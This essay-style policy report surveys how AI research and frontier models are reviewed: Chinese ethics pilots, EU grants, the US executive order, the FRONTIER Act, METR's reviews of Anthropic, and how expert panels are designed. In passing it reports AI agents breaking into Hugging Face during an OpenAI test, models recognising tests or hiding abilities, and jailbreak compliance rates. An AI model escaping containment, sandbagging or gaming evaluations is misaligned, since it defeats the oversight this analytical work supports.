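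The company's committee therefore matters a great deal. The measures require organisations to ensure that it can work independently, but its members may be employees of the company whose project they are judging, and they may lack the knowledge to judge it. Liu Junrong, an ethicist at Guangzhou Medical University, said in 张 (2026, *AI与伦理*) that the ability of ethics committees varies across institutions and that they need members or outside advisers who understand each new technology. Liu was talking about medicine, where such committees have existed for much longer than in AI companies.

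The measures create no penalties of their own and rely on those in older laws on cybersecurity, data, privacy and scientific research. A committee can suspend or end a project that has become too risky. It is unclear how often a company's committee would use that power against its employer.

The industry ministry began testing the system in selected cities on 1 June. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reported that the pilots would take place in provinces and province-level cities that already had national zones for AI development. Each could nominate one or two cities. SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review* reported that provincial authorities had to carry out at least three expert reviews of high-risk projects by 30 November, and that the cities then had to submit summary reports. On 26 August the ministry said it was organising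 reviews in several cities, according to *工信部：正在组织多个城市开展人工智能伦理审查* by the Beijing News reporter 姜 (2026).

The ministry does not appear to have published any results by early December, only days after the pilots ended. Even a province that met its target might report only three cases, about as many as the American pathogen reviewers examined in seven years. The most useful result would be a project that a company's committee approved and the outside experts rejected, because it would show that the second review can correct the first.

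### European grants and conference papers

The European Union also makes research grants conditional on ethics checks, and its system is much larger than Stanford's. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* (Pina et al., 2021) describes this system in the EU's main research programme from 2014 to 2020. Every applicant filled in a checklist of ethics issues and explained any box they ticked. After scientific reviewers ranked the proposals, those in line for funding went through an ethics check. In some schemes, staff first set aside proposals that raised no obvious issue. At least two outside experts screened the others, and serious or complex cases went on to a fuller assessment.

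Applicants and experts often identified different issues, according to EOC (2021), a Cypriot organisation that summarised this study and a later one. That matches Stanford's experience and is a good reason not to rely on applicants' own checklists. The later study also found that people involved saw the attention to personal data as "overkill" that could leave too little effort for other ethical questions. It suggested assigning data protection to separate specialists. An AI panel could have the same problem if privacy, which has detailed legal rules, took attention away from harder questions about misuse.

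Conferences review research after the work is complete. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, began asking authors to discuss the wider effects of their work. Its organisers sent thirteen papers with strong technical reviews to ethics reviewers, then rejected four on ethical grounds and accepted seven on conditions, such as removing a problematic dataset. The conference received more than 9,000 submissions that year, so it rejected fewer than one in two thousand on ethical grounds.

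Reviewers at that stage can judge what the researchers did, while a grant panel has only a plan. But they can't prevent the experiment, and authors whose paper they reject can post it online the same day. Bernstein and colleagues add that by then researchers have settled on their data and methods, which are hard to change. Even a review before funding can come too late. One researcher they interviewed said the panel's advice might have changed the project if the team had not already collected its data.

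### Companies that need no grant

Of these reviews, only China's has much power over a company that trains a frontier model with its own money. Stanford's 2024 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, estimated that training Google's Gemini Ultra cost about $191 million, nearly three times the value of all the research that Stanford's panel had reviewed by then. A company also doesn't need a conference to accept its papers, and may prefer to keep its best methods secret.

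Some companies review their own research. Microsoft's research division set up an ethics programme in 2013 that covers effects on communities and societies as well as on participants. Such a programme can do much of what Stanford's panel does, but management decides how much power it has. Safety policies such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework target dangerous models more directly, but their strongest measures usually apply only after testing reveals a dangerous ability.

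Prior review would have been most useful for the OpenAI test in which AI agents broke into Hugging Face, because that test was a planned experiment. A reviewer could have asked how the company had cut the agents off from the internet, who would watch them and what would make the staff stop the test. The answers might not have revealed the weakness, but someone outside the team would have had a chance to find it.

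Deciding what counts as a project would be harder at a company than at a university. A grant proposal has a budget and a starting date, whereas a large laboratory may run thousands of small experiments, many of which change from day to day. A panel could never read them all, but it could review each large training run and each test that deliberately brings out dangerous behaviour, and leave routine work to something like China's two-member procedure. However, several routine experiments can together produce a dangerous ability that none of them was meant to produce.

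A company could withhold computing power from a project until a panel had reviewed it, as Stanford does with grant money. Managers already have to approve large training runs because the runs compete for chips. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies look for a similar point in how they allocate resources, such as hiring. Managers could still overrule the panel when a competitor was about to release a better model. Only a law could prevent that, and neither American federal law nor the EU's AI Act requires a company to get a frontier research project approved before it starts. The Sanders-Casar bill would require such approval, but Congress has not passed it.

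### Whether a legislature could review projects itself

Stanford's panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year, all from one funding programme at the university. At least two experts read each one, and 16 needed further discussion. Congress could not do this for the whole country, since its members struggle to find time for a handful of AI bills. It also could not safely debate confidential company plans in public.

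Legislators have occasionally tried to judge individual projects. In 2003 the US House of Representatives voted 212 to 210 against cancelling several NIH grants that scientific reviewers had already approved for research on sexual behaviour. Hardly any of the members voting could have read the proposals, and the subject was embarrassing enough to attract votes for cancellation regardless of the quality of the science. Members voting on an AI project could also make the opposite mistake and protect a dangerous experiment because the company employed people in their districts.

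European legislators have found a better way to take part. The law that governs EU research funding excludes cloning people for reproduction, making changes to human genes that children could inherit, and creating embryos solely for research. Ethics experts examine proposals but can't approve a grant for any of these. Legislators could write similar exclusions for AI research and extend them to private companies. They could also require every review panel to publish how many projects it has refused and why, which neither Stanford's panel nor China's committees have to do.

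## Reviewing powerful models before release

While a panel reading a research proposal can judge only the plan, reviewers can test a trained model directly if the company that made it lets them.

### What a reviewer needs

Reviewers need access to more than the public version of a model. The public version refuses many dangerous requests, so testing it shows how well the refusals work but little about what the model could do without them. For this reason, the AI Security Institute had Astra's cyber safeguards switched off before testing it. Reviewers may also want to train the model a little further on dangerous tasks, as a thief with a stolen copy could.

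Tests can still mislead, because a model may recognise a test and behave unusually well, or hide what it can do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists both possibilities among the limitations of its analysis. Internal records can help. For example, logs of employees' use show how the model behaves in ordinary work, and incident reports show what the company's monitors missed.

Rare failures take a lot of time and computing power to find. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one session out of every 1,000. A reviewer who runs 100 sessions has less than a 10% chance of seeing it. The chance of missing it in n sessions is 0.999ⁿ, so the reviewer needs about 3,000 sessions for a 95% chance of seeing it. If each session is a ten-hour attack on a network, the reviewer must run more than forty at once to finish in thirty days. Skilled people then have to interpret the results, and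 AI companies compete to hire the same people.

Finally, reviewers need to be free to publish, because a company can ignore a private warning with few consequences. Some details, such as a working attack, should stay secret, but the company under review often decides which ones.

### The June executive order

The main American arrangement for government review began with an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. He had postponed the signing from 21 May because he worried that the order would get in the way of the American lead over China. The administration had reportedly considered mandatory reviews and dropped them, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). The May draft would have allowed the government up to 90 days with a model before release, and the signed version allows up to 30. Some industry officials wanted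 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency until 1 August to develop classified tests of AI models' cyber abilities. The agencies also had to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

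A developer that takes part can ask whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to thirty days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners", which the government helps to choose. Thirty days is a maximum, so a company could offer only two. Because the government gets access before both the partners and the public, the developer may change the model after the government has finished testing.

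The threshold depends only on cyber ability, so it would not cover a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at breaking into networks.

The order also rules out forcing companies to take part. Nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, notes that the order mentions no consequences for a company that stays out, which leaves agencies room to create incentives. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a different law to impose its controls on Anthropic's two newest models, which other developers probably noticed as they decided whether to cooperate.

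Keeping the tests classified makes it harder for developers to train a model to pass them, but it also makes the government's mistakes harder to find. Mingyan (Iris) Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and applies it, with no outside check. The paper proposes that federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory act as independent assessors, since they already have secure facilities and don't depend on developers' money. They would in effect be an advisory panel inside the classified system, because the agencies would still make the final decision. The paper also recommends that the government publish its criteria for trusted partners.

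Outsiders have little evidence of how the framework has worked, partly because the White House had still not published it in September. OpenAI promised that the government would test Astra, but one company's promise does not show how many models the agencies have examined or whether they have advised against releasing any.

### The government's testing centre

The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, used to publish much more. In late 2024, when it had a different name, it and its British counterpart tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release and published their findings. In 2025, CAISI staff found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI said that an attack using them worked about half the time and that it fixed the flaws within one business day.

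The centre also evaluated models from China's DeepSeek that year. It reported that the most secure of them complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models it used as a reference. It did not need DeepSeek's permission, because anyone can download those models. But it needs the developer's cooperation to evaluate a closed model before release.

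The centre has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research and that in August members of Congress had begun asking why. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute now fills in. The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Even OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

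Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, described a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director. Some observers think this could bring the centre more influence and funding. Critics fear that the White House will soften the centre's findings to please the industry. The move is more worrying because the centre does not publish its findings, which makes any softening harder to detect.

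In June the House science committee approved a bill by Jay Obernolte to put the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would make the centre harder for an administration to neglect. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would go further by having the Energy Department carry out mandatory reviews of advanced AI systems.

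### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have also proposed compulsory review, but by private organisations. They introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with four other members, so it had three sponsors from each party. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House sent the bill to two committees the same day.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A developer's duties depend on its size, measured over the previous three years, and larger developers have all the duties of smaller ones.

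| Developer | Size | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any | Publish a report on each new model by the time of release; report serious incidents, usually within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed verifier |

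The auditor checks whether a company has followed its own framework, which the company can easily do if the framework is weak. The verifier judges whether the framework and the company's safeguards are good enough, including for models that only employees use.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the detailed rules and license the verifiers. Expert panels would advise on granting and revoking licences, so they would judge the verifiers rather than the models. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for computation, revenue and spending but could not lower them. This is a strange choice because developers keep building more capable models with the same amount of computation, and only Congress could extend the rules to a dangerous model trained below the threshold.

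Suppose a verifier finishes an unfavourable assessment on 1 September. It must send the assessment to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer cannot ask for a gentler version first. The developer has until 15 September to describe what it has done or intends to do about the recommended fixes. The verifier then has seven days to say whether those steps are adequate. By 1 October the developer must send the verifier's opinion to the Under Secretary and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the assessment. Officials can read the full version, and the Under Secretary can review redactions that look too broad.

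An unfavourable assessment would not by itself stop a release. A verifier must report at least every six months, and within seven days of determining that new abilities have invalidated an earlier favourable finding, but the developer need not wait for either report before releasing a model. Under the bill, the developer would risk a fine of up to $1 million a day for withholding records or missing a deadline, but not for failing to make a recommended fix. The verifier must refer a case to the Commerce Secretary only if it thinks a catastrophe is imminent, and the Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model by emergency order.

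The standard involves a value choice. Safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. Suppose a model promises $5 billion in benefits and has a 10% chance of enabling an attack that does $10 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, so a verifier who compared only expected values would approve the model. Another verifier might consider a 10% chance of disaster unacceptable for almost any benefit. Congress could set a maximum probability for each kind of harm, but the bill leaves the choice to the Under Secretary's rules and a private contractor's judgment.

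In September OpenAI endorsed the bill's independent audits, the first time it had backed a federal requirement for outside assessment, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026). The bill would also override closely related state laws, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). This may be part of its appeal to developers.

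If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, the licensing rules would be due by 30 June. Developers would have a year from the first suitable licence to hire a verifier, which would then have up to six months to report. The first assessment could arrive as late as the end of 2028, even if the Under Secretary issued a suitable licence on the day the rules came out.

### Whether developers would choose lenient verifiers

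The idea of licensed private verifiers comes from a 2019 proposal for "regulatory markets" by Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. A government would decide what result it wanted and require companies to buy oversight from a licensed private regulator. For self-driving cars, it could set a maximum accident rate and let each regulator decide how to keep its customers below it. The regulators would compete for business, and the government would take licences away from those whose customers did badly. Private regulators could pay for technical talent and change their methods faster than a government agency could.

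Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, praises the FRONTIER Act because it sets one public standard but does not fix a testing method in law. Verifiers can therefore improve their methods as models change.

One objection is that a developer will hire whichever verifier is easiest to satisfy. The bill's highest tier would have very few customers, so a strict verifier that lost one might lose much of its income. The threat of losing a licence is also weaker than it would be for verifiers of self-driving cars. Car crashes are common enough to count, but an AI catastrophe may be so rare that a careless verifier has as clean a record as a careful one for many years.

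Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. These auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested a remedy. For a randomly chosen group of factories, they assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories also reduced their pollution, which suggests that honest auditing can change behaviour when a regulator acts on it.

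The July bill includes something like the rechecks, because the Under Secretary could order a new assessment to reproduce earlier findings. But developers would still choose their verifiers, which gives a verifier that wants its contract renewed a reason to be lenient. Conflict-of-interest rules can exclude verifiers that own shares in their customers, but they can hardly remove this incentive. The bill would also protect verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. That protection may be necessary to persuade anyone to take the work, but it is hard to reconcile with Fathom's promise of verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes".

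On 19 November Trahan proposed revisions on access, the assignment of evaluators and corrective orders, all weak points in the July text. Assignment probably matters most, because the Gujarat experiment suggests that an auditor's honesty depends heavily on who hires and pays the auditor. Corrective orders could require fixes that a developer might otherwise leave undone. The July text already provides access to records, staff and systems, but only those "reasonably necessary" for the assessment, and it lets developers impose security conditions. A company that wanted to delay could dispute both what is necessary and what conditions apply.

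### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Some outside review already happens by agreement. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has examined several of Anthropic's risk assessments. Anthropic's August report considered misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe undetected misalignment was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit much of the remaining harm.

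Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models not being capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and gave much less credit to the company's training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Their conclusion offers limited reassurance because the next model may well be more capable.

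Jurkovic and colleagues read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples missing from the public one. Those examples led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

They worked from that internal document alone and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments. The review came out about three months after the date it assessed, so it could not have informed the decision to release the models.

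METR had much better access when it reviewed how far AI was speeding up AI research. Anthropic supplied extensive internal data and a private version of its report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, citing its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models.

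Better access also came with more secrecy. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Readers could therefore see where the gaps were but could not check the reasoning behind them.

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to restrain it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges was responding to a September essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who promised outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees and compared them to supervisors who work inside banks.

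METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic. Earlier in 2026, its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk. METR has also worked with Anthropic's rivals, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Google, Meta and OpenAI as well as Anthropic. But Anthropic can take back any authority it gives METR, as Gyges says, while a bank cannot dismiss its government supervisor.

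### Missing expertise and missing power

| | June order | FRONTIER Act, July text | METR's October review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | If the developer agrees | Required for the largest developers | None for this review |
| Internal records | Not specified | Required, within limits | Anthropic's internal risk report |
| Time | Up to 30 days | Continuous, with a report at least every six months | A "relatively lightweight" review |
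| Publication | Tests are classified | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | Published in full, though Anthropic had a veto |
| Power to stop a release | None | Only the Commerce Secretary, by emergency order, if a catastrophic risk is imminent | None |

METR mainly lacks legal power. Its staff found weaknesses in Anthropic's case while working from a single document, and more access improved their work. A law could guarantee them that access and let someone other than the developer decide what to withhold. The NSA similarly has the expertise to test cyber abilities but cannot require a company to hand over a model.

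The civilian testing centre has no right to demand every new model, and such a right would do little while the centre has only $10 million a year and no permanent director. Congress could provide both the right and the money, but hiring would still take time.

The FRONTIER Act would provide more legal power, but there could be too few people to use it. Its sponsors seem to expect this. Under the bill, the deadline for hiring a verifier would not begin to run until the Under Secretary has licensed one "with capacity to accept an engagement", and the bill would have the Government Accountability Office report every year on whether there are enough verifiers.

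METR's doubts about misalignment are harder to resolve, because they come partly from the state of the science. Although a legislature can require a company to open its records, it cannot require a reliable test for hidden aims if nobody has invented one. But it can decide what happens in the meantime. Under Anthony Aguirre's wording, a developer that could not show with high assurance that it could control a more powerful system would have to wait. The July text of the FRONTIER Act requires verifiers to describe the limits of their assessments, but does not make a developer delay a release because of those limits.

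## Choosing the experts and combining their judgments

Nobody has a reliable test for hidden aims in AI models, so reviewers have to rely partly on judgment, and capable reviewers can disagree about the same model. A panel's conclusion therefore depends on who its members are and how they combine their opinions.

### Whom to appoint

The right mix of fields depends on the question. A panel asked whether Astra can break into hardened networks needs people who attack networks for a living and a statistician who can tell whether occasional successes reflect ability or luck. If the panel is asked how much damage criminals could do with that ability, someone who runs a hospital's computers may know more than the model's designers, because the damage depends on how quickly hospitals patch their software.

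Within a field, reputation is a poor guide to judgment. In a 2011 study by Mark Burgman and colleagues, specialists predicted how well they and their peers would do on a set of technical questions, then answered them. The specialists largely agreed about who was best, but their rankings predicted the scores poorly. A selection committee would probably learn more from a short test with known answers than from a list of publications.

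The hardest choice is whether to include people paid by AI companies. At a United Nations briefing in July 2026, the journalist Maria Ressa said that 91% of the previous year's notable models came from the private sector. A panel that excludes everyone with industry ties loses most of the people who have trained a frontier model. It may fail to request the right internal records because none of its members know they exist.

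The best evidence for excluding experts with financial ties to the companies they review comes from medicine. Genevieve Pham-Kanter (2014) studied the votes of almost 1,400 advisers on the FDA's drug committees. The average adviser voted for a company's drug about 52% of the time, compared with 63% for advisers with financial ties only to that company and 84% for those who served on its advisory board but not on a competitor's. Advisers who also had ties to competitors showed no such bias.

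Biased members don't always change the result, but they can when the vote is close. Peter Lurie and colleagues (2006) examined 221 FDA committee meetings and found that removing members with conflicts of interest would have made most votes less favourable to the drug, but would not have reversed any majority. In 2005, a panel voted 17 to 15 to let Vioxx, a painkiller linked to heart attacks, return to the market. The New York Times found that ten members had consulted for makers of the drugs under review, and nine of them had voted for Vioxx. Without those ten members, the vote would have been 14 to 8 against.

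Ties to several companies would be less reassuring in AI, where rival developers often want the same light rules.

Disclosing a conflict of interest helps less than it seems to. In an experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005), people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who earned more when the estimates were too high. Advisers who had to disclose this incentive exaggerated more than those who did not, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough.

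The World Health Organization's cancer agency uses a better rule. Scientists with a conflict of interest can attend its reviews as "invited specialists" and share what they know, but they can't draft the conclusions or vote. An AI panel could question a developer's engineers in the same way and then ask them to leave. It would still have to decide how to treat former employees who hold company shares, academics who depend on a developer's computing credits, and people who have staked their reputations on catastrophe being likely or impossible.

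### Why nine people can beat one

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out why a majority can be more reliable than its members. Suppose nine people each judge whether a model is dangerous, and each is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is right whenever at least five of them are. There are 126 ways to choose the five who are right, and each has a probability of 0.7⁵ × 0.3⁴, or about 0.00136, so the probability that exactly five are right is 17.2%. The probabilities for six, seven, eight and nine are calculated the same way.

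| Members who are right | Number of ways | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 126 | 17.2% |
| 6 | 84 | 26.7% |
| 7 | 36 | 26.7% |
| 8 | 9 | 15.6% |
| 9 | 1 | 4.0% |
| At least 5 | 256 | about 90% |

Now suppose that half the time all nine rely on the same evidence, such as one developer's test report, and vote as one. In those cases the panel is right 70% of the time, the same as a single member. Its overall accuracy is then 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 70% = 80%, which is half the gain it would otherwise get from having nine members.

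Adding members would recover little of the lost accuracy. An enormous panel would be right almost every time its members judged independently, but only 70% of the time when they shared the evidence. With half the cases of each kind, its overall accuracy could not exceed 85%. The nine-member panel could reach 85% by reducing the cases with shared evidence from half to a quarter. Paying for a second, separate set of tests may therefore be worth more than any number of extra members.

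By the same arithmetic, a majority vote is less accurate than a single member's judgment when members are usually wrong. If each member is right only 40% of the time, the majority on a panel of nine is right about 27% of the time. Members might do that badly if they had all learned from older, weaker AI models.

Language models are an extreme case of shared evidence. Researchers asked 241 of them, from 33 developers, how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than among human experts. The models were trained on much of the same text, so 241 answers may contain little more information than a handful would.

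Panels will be tempted to use AI forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several models are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional records of prediction. A panel could sensibly consult such a model, but it shouldn't count ten such models as ten members.

### Four ways to combine opinions

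In the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, the panel members do not have to meet. An organiser sends everyone the same questions, and they answer anonymously and give reasons. The anonymity lets a junior member contradict a famous one. The organiser then circulates the answers and reasons, and each member can revise their own. After two or three rounds, the organiser reports the average or median and how much the answers still differ.

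Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments on Delphi. The method did better than a simple average of the members' first answers in twelve studies, worse in two and equally well in two. It did better than ordinary face-to-face groups in five studies, worse in one and equally well in two. Many of those tests used students and general-knowledge questions, so they are weaker evidence about specialists facing a new technology. Fred Woudenberg, an earlier reviewer, suspected that Delphi groups converge mainly because members feel pressure to conform. An organiser can check for this by asking everyone who moves towards the middle which argument persuaded them.

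Structured elicitation aims for probabilities rather than agreement. The organiser first turns a vague worry into a question with a checkable answer, such as whether a model will complete a certain attack by a certain date. Members then give a best guess and a range. In the mathematician Roger Cooke's version, they also answer test questions whose answers the organiser knows. If a member's "90% certain" ranges contain the truth only four times in ten, that member is overconfident and gets little weight in the final estimate. Abigail Colson and Cooke (2017) found that weighting experts this way beat equal weights in most of 33 professional studies, including on questions that they hadn't used to set the weights.

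Panels that write reports usually draft by consensus. A small team writes a text, the others comment, and the team revises it until nobody objects strongly enough to block it. Members who still disagree may be able to add a note of dissent. The main weakness is that people in discussion tend to repeat what everyone already knows. Psychologists test this by giving each member of a group some common facts and some private ones, arranged so that only the full set reveals the best choice. Li Lu and colleagues (2012) combined 65 such studies and found that these groups were eight times less likely to find the best choice than groups in which everyone had all the facts. On an AI panel, the only member who noticed something odd in a log might never mention it.

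Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) found that groups solved such puzzles more often when their members disagreed at the start, even if none of them had the right answer at first. A chair could apply this by collecting written opinions before the first meeting.

Majority voting is the fastest method. Reid Hastie and Tatsuya Kameda (2005) found in simulations and experiments that it performed about as well as far more laborious rules. But voting one after another can distort the result, because later voters may follow earlier ones. The FDA's advisers used to vote this way, and in 2007 the agency made them vote simultaneously to prevent this.

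A panel's votes can also contradict each other when a question has two parts. Suppose a panel should declare a model dangerous only if it can attack hospitals and its safeguards are weak. Ana thinks both are true. Ben thinks the model can attack hospitals but has strong safeguards. Chloe thinks it has weak safeguards but can't attack hospitals. Two of the three agree with each part, so if the panel votes on the parts separately, it declares the model dangerous. But only Ana thinks both parts are true, so if the panel votes on the conclusion, it clears the model by two to one. A legislature that creates a panel should therefore specify which vote counts.

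### What AI experts answer when someone asks

The best-known survey of AI researchers, run by the group AI Impacts in 2023, drew 2,778 responses. About 20,000 people were invited, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, so roughly one in seven replied. Of those, 1,321 estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives their median estimate as 5% and their mean as 16.2%. A minority with very high estimates pulled up the mean. A legislature that multiplied the probability by the harm would get a result more than three times as large if it used the mean instead of the median.

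The wording also affected the answers. Another group of respondents estimated the chance that the same outcome would result from humans being unable to control advanced AI. Their median was 10%, although loss of control is only one possible cause. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, declined to take part because he thought many questions assumed an "existential-risk perspective". AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that it asks similar questions in several ways to detect effects of wording, and reports them.

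The choice of respondents may matter even more. The organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience nearly the same question beforehand, and the mean answer was 50.5%.

For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) invited 99,516 people who had published AI papers to take a survey in the summer of 2024, and asked what one thing most worried them. About 7.6% began the questionnaire, and 4.3% gave usable answers. Of these respondents, only 3% named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use and 9% misinformation. The team presents these results as a corrective to AI safety work's focus on long-term, speculative risks, but they don't contradict the 2023 survey. Someone can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about fraud, which is already happening.

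*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a recent Delphi study, produced more alarming numbers. It surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025 about 24 kinds of risk. The experts gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations added no new safeguards. For "dangerous capabilities", such as skill in deception or cyberattack, the average was 21.5%, with a 95% interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. That interval shows only how precisely the team measured the panel's average opinion, which could still be far from the truth.

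A catastrophe in this study could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and a single bad hurricane can cost $100 billion. The numbers are also hard to combine because the 18 risks overlap. If the risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by late 2030 would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. The experts' estimates don't imply a chance that high, but a legislature using such a study should ask for the combined figure.

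### How accurate they have been

Forecasts with dates can be checked. In a 2022 tournament, 169 subject specialists and superforecasters predicted events ranging from AI test scores to human extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions whose answers are now known. Specialists gave AI an 8.6% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters gave it 2.3%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, specialists had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%.

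The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, as Condorcet's reasoning would suggest. But the group as a whole underestimated AI, and taking the median can't remove an error that everyone shares. Forecasters' accuracy on the short-term questions also had no clear relation to their beliefs about extinction. A panel can therefore use test questions to find good judges of next year's models, but not to decide whose view of the next fifty years to trust.

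The same institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys experts every month. In spring 2026 it asked them to forecast the longest software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The median forecast was 3.4 hours. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that METR measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed.

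The panel disagreed more about mathematics. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a 2025 question about whether AI would, by 2040, solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. A quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance and another quarter gave 30%. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI system's solution to a Millennium Prize Problem.

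Some of the LEAP panel's questions ask members to predict what most members will later believe, which is different from predicting what will happen. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* first presented the answers as plain probabilities, and the institute corrected the description after readers objected. Legislators would be even more likely than careful forecasters to make this mistake, so a panel should print the exact question next to every number.

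### Two international panels

Governments now have two large expert assessments of AI, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has led both. The International AI Safety Report grew out of a 2023 summit in Britain. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published its second edition in February, with contributions from more than 100 experts. In July, a new 40-member United Nations panel, which Bengio co-chairs with Ressa, published the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026).

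| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the authors | The chair | The Secretary-General proposes 40 names and the General Assembly appoints them |
| Subject | Emerging risks from the most capable general-purpose models | Opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI |
| Role of governments | Over 30 countries and organisations nominate advisers who comment on drafts | They appoint the members, who serve in a personal capacity |
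| Role of AI companies | Several, including OpenAI and Anthropic, review drafts | Some members work for technology companies |
| Who decides the wording | The chair and the writing team | The panel |
| Disagreement | Advisers can have their differing views noted | A statement that no member need endorse every point |

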